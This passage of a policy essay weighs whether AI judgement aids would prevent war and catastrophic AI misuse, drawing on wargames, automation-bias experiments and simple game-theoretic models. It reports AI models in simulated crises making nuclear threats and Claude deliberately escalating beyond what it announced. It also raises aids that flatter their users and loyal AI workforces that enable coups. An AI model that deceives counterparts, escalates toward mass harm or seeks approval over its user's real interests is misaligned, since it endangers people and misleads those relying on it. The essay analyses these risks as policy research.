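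Payne's newer models were better at telling opponents apart. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, and both descriptions largely fitted how the opponent had played. But at least one side still made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

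All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of an accident, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme (a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other). No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The models often predicted well but failed at some of the most important moments. In one game with a deadline, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude wrote that its opponent's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Claude had described its opponent's past conduct correctly but missed how the deadline had changed GPT-5.2's position, since a player about to lose for good has little reason to hold back. Jervis thought human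 leaders might often make the same kind of mistake.

GPT-5.2 made a different error about Claude. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its written reasoning shows that this was deliberate. GPT-5.2 concluded instead that Claude either could not foresee how others would interpret its actions or could not control its own escalation. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 usually did what it had announced and seems to have assumed that any competent opponent would do the same.

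The models also did not reliably correct errors they had identified. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure could push its judgement towards worst-case interpretations, and later in the same scenario it launched its expanded nuclear campaign. Students who had learned about the attribution error still made it, and these models seem to have had a similar problem. An AI aid that describes a possible bias well may therefore still not have allowed for it in its advice.

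Payne's games do not show that AI advice would make a real government more aggressive. No people played them, so we do not know whether officials would have done better under the same rules. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have made concessions look pointless. The instructions described the leadership of one of the two states as tolerant of risk, and the models may have just played the part. A model acting as a ruler might answer quite differently as an adviser asked to list a plan's dangers.

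The games do show that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that it lost them all, but it won 75 per cent of games with one. Its typical peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios in which they appeared. Even so, a government that tested an AI aid only in calm conditions could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

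### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Armed forces already use AI to help them make decisions. In the war with Iran, the American military reportedly relied on a targeting system called Maven to give commanders, in minutes, information that used to take hours or days. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested how future officers respond to advice from such a system.

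Researchers tested for two opposite errors: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is reliable. An example of algorithm aversion occurred in 1988, when the combat system on the American warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

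The experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

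Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These rounds include many in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates when it was wrong were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, and it mattered little to them whether the adviser was a human or a machine. Hearing about the testing had almost no effect on members of the public.

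Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets could also check the AI's advice against a picture, whereas a president told that a rival will back down has no comparable way to check that prediction.

The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds they counted matches the total for all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. Many of the people who seem to have rejected correct advice may simply have kept an answer that was already right.

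The need to avoid both errors makes it hard to say how closely a person should check an AI aid. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time. An official overrules it in 80 per cent of the cases where it is wrong, but also in 10 per cent of the cases where it is right. The final answer is right

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89

of the time, so the official has made the result slightly worse. With an aid that was right only 70 per cent of the time, the same official would raise accuracy to 87 per cent. But accuracy treats all mistakes alike. If the aid's rare errors include a false report of a nuclear attack, an official who catches most of them is worth far more than the lost percentage point.

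Better aids may also make their users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If AI forecasters keep improving, officials may have stopped checking them by the time one makes a serious error.

People are likely to distrust AI advice most when it is unwelcome. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a particular kind of treaty to slow down AI, a cause on which Alexander's movement was spending heavily. They gave probabilities of 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. Alexander had just predicted in Astral Codex Ten that other people would be too stubborn to trust such forecasts, but admits to rejecting these "the first time they really challenge my worldview". Alexander had some reason for doubt,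 since nobody has tested AI forecasters much on such unusual events, but a leader planning a war could nearly always give the same reason for ignoring a forecast.

### Which errors the tests have reached

Overconfidence has received the most attention. The tournaments penalise it, and the best AI systems do well in them partly because their designers correct for it. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, describes statistical adjustments that counter the biases of the underlying models. De Neufville still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning. Friedman showed that a two-minute explanation slightly reduces people's overconfidence. The trials of AI help measured overall accuracy, so they do not show how much of any improvement came from greater caution.

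Payne's games come closest to testing whether AI systems recognise a rival's fear. The models often described their opponents well, but the projection and the misread deadline show that they could miss the reasons for an opponent's behaviour. None of these studies tested whether an AI aid helps a person notice that a rival is frightened, and Kahn and colleagues' cadets had to identify an aircraft but did not have to explain why it was there.

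False estimates of military strength have had even less attention. Most questions in the forecasting tournaments are about events that will soon either happen or not, whereas an estimate of strength concerns a war that may never take place. Payne gave the models descriptions of each side's forces, so they did not have to work out who was stronger from incomplete evidence. These tests therefore do not cover the sort of mistake Russia made about Ukraine in 2022.

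Past crises would make poor tests, because a model trained on accounts of 1914 or 1962 can draw on the known outcome. Researchers could instead invent a dispute in which only they know how strong the rival is and whether it is motivated by fear or greed. They could randomly give half the participating officials an AI aid and compare the two groups' estimates and decisions. To measure flattery as well, they could falsely tell some officials beforehand that their own army was stronger, and see whether the aid's answers corrected that belief.

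## Whether better judgement would prevent catastrophic uses of AI

An AI aid could pass every accuracy test and still fail to prevent a catastrophe, because its user might ignore it or want the catastrophe to happen. The case for building such aids therefore depends partly on why people do terrible things.

### The hope and its premises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that AI could help people deal with dangers that AI creates. (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very powerful AI.) They write that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving events, and that forecasting systems with a strong record could give rival parties the same expectations. They want people to start on these tools now, because a delay of a few months could let a dangerous capability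 arrive before the tool that protects against it.

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours takes up the proposal in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding, poor foresight or a failure to cooperate, rather than a wish to do harm. It cites Fearon on the difficulty of sharing information and making promises, so it also hopes for tools that help negotiate and monitor agreements.

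The earlier *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) is more cautious. It describes a workshop in which experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and concludes that an AI adviser could challenge leaders' assumptions and widen the range of options. But people who trusted the adviser too much could all converge on its opinion, and one expert compared using it to having Henry Kissinger at the table.

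The hope that AI reasoning aids will prevent catastrophic uses of AI rests on five premises:

1. Many catastrophes come from error.
2. AI aids can correct such errors.
3. The people who decide would use the aids and heed them.
4. Once their beliefs were correct, they would hold back.
5. What holds for war also holds for the misuse of AI.

The aids could be worth having even if each premise held only some of the time. Suppose errors cause half of all catastrophes. If aids could correct the error 70 per cent of the time, leaders heeded the correction 70 per cent of the time, and those who heeded it held back 70 per cent of the time, the aids would prevent about 17 per cent of catastrophes. Even if errors are common and aids can correct many of them, the premises that leaders would heed the corrections and then hold back need a closer look.

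### Whether leaders would heed an aid

During the Taiwan exercise, Chivvis and Kavanagh offered the experts an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military actions and explained their likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how it worked before they would trust it, and to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. The AI became "just another voice in the process". That is a sensible way to treat a new adviser, but decision-makers can then reject an accurate warning, as happened with the warnings about the Strait of Hormuz in 2026.

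Unlike Putin's intelligence chief, an AI aid can't be humiliated. But officials choose the aid, write the questions and carry the answers to the ruler. If the ruler punishes bad news, they may stop asking questions that could produce it. The aid may also learn to seek its user's approval instead of serving the user's real interests, a problem that Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes as unsolved.

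A leader who dislikes one AI aid's answer can try another. Suppose a leader thinks an attack has an even chance of success and can consult five aids, each of which independently gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. If the leader consults only one and it predicts success, the estimate should rise to 80 per cent. But a leader who keeps asking until an aid predicts success will find one 67 per cent of the time even when the attack will fail. Someone who knew only that at least one of the five had predicted success should put the chance of success at about 60 per cent, while a leader who forgets the earlier answers will still put it at 80 per cent.

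Real models are trained on much the same data, so their answers would agree more often than this. That makes it harder to get a favourable answer by asking several models, but also harder to notice a mistake that all the models share.

It also matters which agency builds an AI aid. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect that agency to gain influence over decisions, and they expect the best-funded agency, which in the United States is the Department of Defense, to build the most capable aid. Schub found that defence officials said less than diplomats about an adversary's aims when giving advice, and an aid built by a defence department might have the same gap.

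A government could reduce these problems by letting several agencies and the legislature consult decision aids separately, and by keeping a dated record of the forecasts. A leader who ignored a warning would then have to explain why, but only where somebody could demand an explanation. Leaders who accept such arrangements probably already listen to their advisers, so the aids may do the least good for the leaders who make the worst errors.

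### Whether a corrected belief would lead to restraint

Suppose Orla's government can release an AI-designed computer worm into Tarn's networks. If the worm stays there, Orla gains 20. If it spreads around the world, it does 200 in damage. Orla's leaders put the chance of global spread at 5 per cent, which makes the attack worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200, or 9, so they release the worm. The true chance is 20 per cent, which makes the attack worth −24. If a decision aid corrected their estimate, and they cared about all of the damage, they would not release it.

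Now suppose that only a tenth of the damage would fall on Orla, and that its leaders do not care about the rest. At the true chance of 20 per cent, the attack is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20, or 12, to them. They release the worm knowing the risk. The act and the damage would look the same to an observer in both cases, but better judgement would have prevented them only in the first.

Some people who accept a risk in this way do care about the victims. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from the research organisation RAND, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that competition leads companies to cut corners on safety. He notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for relaxing safeguards if other companies did so. A company may understand the danger and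 still think that if it held back alone, it would lose the market without making anyone safer. A better forecast of the danger would not change that calculation unless it also helped the companies act together.

### Fear of a rival's AI

Misuse of AI covers acts with very different motives. The act most like a war caused by error is a strike on a rival's AI project by a state that fears being left behind.

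Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important field. They expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and therefore to attack the rival's data centres with computer viruses or bombs before the superintelligence is finished.

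Suppose Orla would lose 30 by striking Tarn's project, and the strike would stop the project half the time. If Tarn finished the project and came to dominate Orla, Orla would lose 100. The strike makes sense only if the chance that the project would lead to dominance is above 60 per cent. If Orla's leaders put that chance at 80 per cent when it was really 30, correcting their estimate would prevent the attack. They might also overrate the strike. If it would stop the project only one time in five, it would not make sense even if dominance were otherwise certain.

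Leaders could plausibly make both mistakes. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely attack a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. Destroying every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead would require thousands of uncertain steps to all work, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state with artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks) would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail.

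*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also doubts that either could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war.

The danger depends on what leaders believe, as Karl Mueller stresses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A RAND exercise gives some evidence of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever had it first wanted the American government to respond more aggressively. Their plans would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures, during which somebody might have questioned that belief.

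In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge a preventive war over AGI unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. An attack to keep a monopoly might involve less error, because the attacker would know from experience what the technology could do.

Data centres have already come under attack for other reasons. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in April that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had struck commercial data centres and had threatened an OpenAI site in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. These attacks show that data centres are convenient targets, but Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop a rival from gaining an AI lead.

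### A ruler with an obedient army

A ruler who wants to seize power usually needs thousands of soldiers and officials to obey illegal orders, and some of them may refuse. In a footnote to his essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon cites Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning that a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project could instead create an AI workforce loyal to one person. This workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

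The ruler would knowingly take away the citizens' freedom, and is likely to be wrong only about the chance of success. Suppose the ruler values success at 100, failure at -100 and not trying at 0, and so will attempt a coup if the chance of success seems to be above 50 per cent. Correcting the ruler's estimate from 60 per cent to 30 would prevent the coup, but correcting it from 40 per cent to 70 would cause one. An aid that also suggested ways to improve the odds would make a coup more likely.

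Hitler would have been more dangerous with a better understanding of his opponents, and the same is true of this ruler. But officers, judges and engineers may not realise what the ruler is preparing until it is too late to resist, and a tool that helped them see it sooner could prevent the coup. This is one reason 80,000 Hours wants many people and institutions to have such tools. Forethought accepts that some of them could help small groups gain and keep power.

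### A group that wants mass harm

Some people would use AI to kill as many people as they could. Fearon writes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that if AI let individuals everywhere make and release deadly pathogens, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

Members of a group that wants to cause a catastrophe may be right about the consequences of their actions. They are more likely to be mistaken about methods, and those mistakes protect everyone else. Fearon suggests that one obstacle for such groups has been the difficulty of producing and spreading a biological or chemical weapon on a large scale, even for those who know how to make one. An aid to judgement that corrected their mistakes could help them overcome this obstacle. It might still persuade a recruit who had been misled about the plan to leave, but it would not dissuade those who had understood it from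 the start. To stop them, others would have to deny them the means, detect the plot or prepare vaccines. An AI that refused to help them would also do more good than one that improved their reasoning.

80,000 Hours guesses that people with truly malicious aims are uncommon, and concludes that AI decision-making tools will probably prevent more harm than they enable. But the conclusion also depends on how much damage those few people can do. Suppose 100 groups control dangerous AI. Ninety-nine would cause a catastrophe only by mistake, each with a 1 per cent chance, and one wants to cause a catastrophe and has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.99 + 0.5, or 1.49. If the tools halve the chance of a mistake but raise the malicious group's chance of success to 80 per cent, the expected number falls to about 1.30. If mistakes were half as likely to begin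 with, the same tools would raise the expected number from about 1.00 to 1.05.

The comparison between catastrophic uses of AI and war by error fits a frightened state if that state exaggerates the danger. It partly fits a ruler, whose overconfidence an aid to judgement might correct, and it fits poorly for a group that wants mass harm.

### When both rivals have aids

In the opening essay of Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that advanced AI could ease the security dilemma. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a new weapon. She doubts that rivals would accept a single system under the United Nations. Instead, each could build its own, but they would agree on how to test the systems, what assumptions to use and how to present the results. Even partly similar forecasts could give diplomats a common starting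 point.

In the earlier bargaining example, Orla and Tarn put their own chances of winning at 0.7 and 0.6, and with combined war costs of 0.2 they could not settle. Suppose a forecast that both respect gives Orla a 0.55 chance and Tarn 0.45. If each side moves only halfway towards it, their estimates become 0.625 and 0.525. These exceed 1 by 0.15, which is less than the cost of war, so a settlement is possible even if neither side trusts the forecast completely.

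Secret aids, even accurate ones, could have the opposite effect. Suppose each state's forces are equally likely to be strong or weak, and neither government knows how good its own forces are. A strong army beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and armies of the same kind are evenly matched. Without aids, both governments put their chances of winning at 0.5. Each government then gets an aid that correctly assesses its own forces but has no information about the rival's. A state that learns its army is strong should raise its estimate to 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8, and one that learns its army is weak should lower it to 0.35.

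| Actual forces | Sum of the two estimates without aids | With secret aids | With a shared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strong | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| One strong, one weak | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both weak | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If the combined costs of war are 0.2, two strong states with secret aids no longer have a bargaining range, even though both aids are perfectly calibrated. Fey and Ramsay would answer that each state should become less confident when it sees the other standing firm. Officials probably would not, especially if they thought their own aid was better than their rival's.

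A shared forecast requires secret information from both states, but each has a reason to supply figures that make it look strong. Forethought proposes AI mediators that hear private information from both sides without passing it on, but admits that states would sometimes still benefit from misleading them. Kreps similarly recognises that a state that opens its systems to others may lose out to one that keeps its own secret. China, for example, might think secrecy gave it an advantage in a crisis.

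Even an honest forecast that both governments share might be unreliable. Fearon argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that military forecasts often concern events for which there are no real test data, so it would be very hard to tell whether AI had made them better or "highly misleading". Success at forecasting elections and car sales would not settle that question. Two governments that trusted the same bad forecast could still reach a settlement, which requires only that their estimates be compatible. But they might also both wrongly believe that a limited attack would stay limited.

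A rival's use of AI could create new misunderstandings. Chivvis and Kavanagh found that their experts struggled greatly to interpret China's moves when they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen them. They expect leaders to read a risky move by an AI as intentional when it might be a malfunction. An experiment they cite, by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, supports this. People were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when only a human operator was involved.

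### Whether AI competition creates a commitment problem

A forecast that both states share may also make war more attractive. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's explanations for war to a period of rapid AI progress, when the commitment problem looks especially serious.

Suppose Tarn is about to build an AI that will bring benefits worth 300, and promises Orla 100 of them. Once Tarn has the AI, it may be strong enough to keep everything. An ordinary treaty-breaker has to fear sanctions or the loss of allies, but with overwhelming power Tarn could ignore them. A strike now would leave Orla with 30, so Orla should wait only if the chance that Tarn will keep its promise is above 30 per cent. If an accurate forecast puts that chance at 20 per cent, Orla attacks.

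Fearon's own essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection weakens this argument. If nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had fallen behind, the leading state could not simply invade it, and the weaker state could still respond to threats by raising the risk of nuclear war, so the shift in power would be smaller than assumed. States without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have no such protection. Leaders could also act on the fear before anyone had shown it to be false, so an aid that gave a sober account of what AI can do in war might help. Mueller similarly urges governments not to oversell AI's military potential to an insecure rival.

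### Whether AI could verify an agreement

If both states would accept limits on AI but neither trusts the other to keep to them, AI might help to monitor the agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' collection why ordinary inspection would be difficult. Inspectors could visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's armed forces. But AI is used throughout the economy, and its military and civilian forms look alike, so an inspector who saw enough to check an agreement would also see military and commercial secrets.

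Forethought suggests an AI auditor that could examine the secrets without revealing them. Two parties would agree on the questions, such as whether one of them was training a forbidden system. The auditor would read that party's records, ask for anything that seemed missing, and report its answers and how confident it was that nobody had deceived it. The operators would then delete the records from its servers.

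Forethought considers the auditor harder to build than most of its other proposals. A government could show the auditor false records, so one of the first projects Forethought suggests is a system that tries to detect whether its surroundings are real. Each side would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the auditor. One possible step is a way to prove exactly what code is running on a computer when both parties are in the room with it.

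Finding a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. Suppose Tarn would gain 50 by secretly finishing a forbidden AI, but would lose 30 if Orla discovered the project in time. Tarn has reason to cheat unless the chance of timely discovery is above 62.5 per cent. If inspectors need three months to find the project and Tarn needs a year to finish it, Orla has nine months to act. If Tarn needs only two months, the inspectors would be too late even if they never missed a violation.

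Vaynman and Volpe would rather regulate what states do with AI than AI itself. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" and agree to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by using distinct hardware. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which could reveal large projects without exposing the code. These methods might miss a small project, but would require much less trust.

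Correct beliefs could also reduce the temptation to cheat if the forbidden AI would endanger the state that built it. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding risks such as misuse or loss of control to a model of the AI race could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose Tarn's secret project had a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which Tarn would lose 200. The project would then be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 200, or −25, and Tarn would have no reason to cheat even if nobody could catch it. If the true chance of disaster were 10 per cent, the project would be worth 25, and Tarn would want to go ahead even with an accurate forecast.
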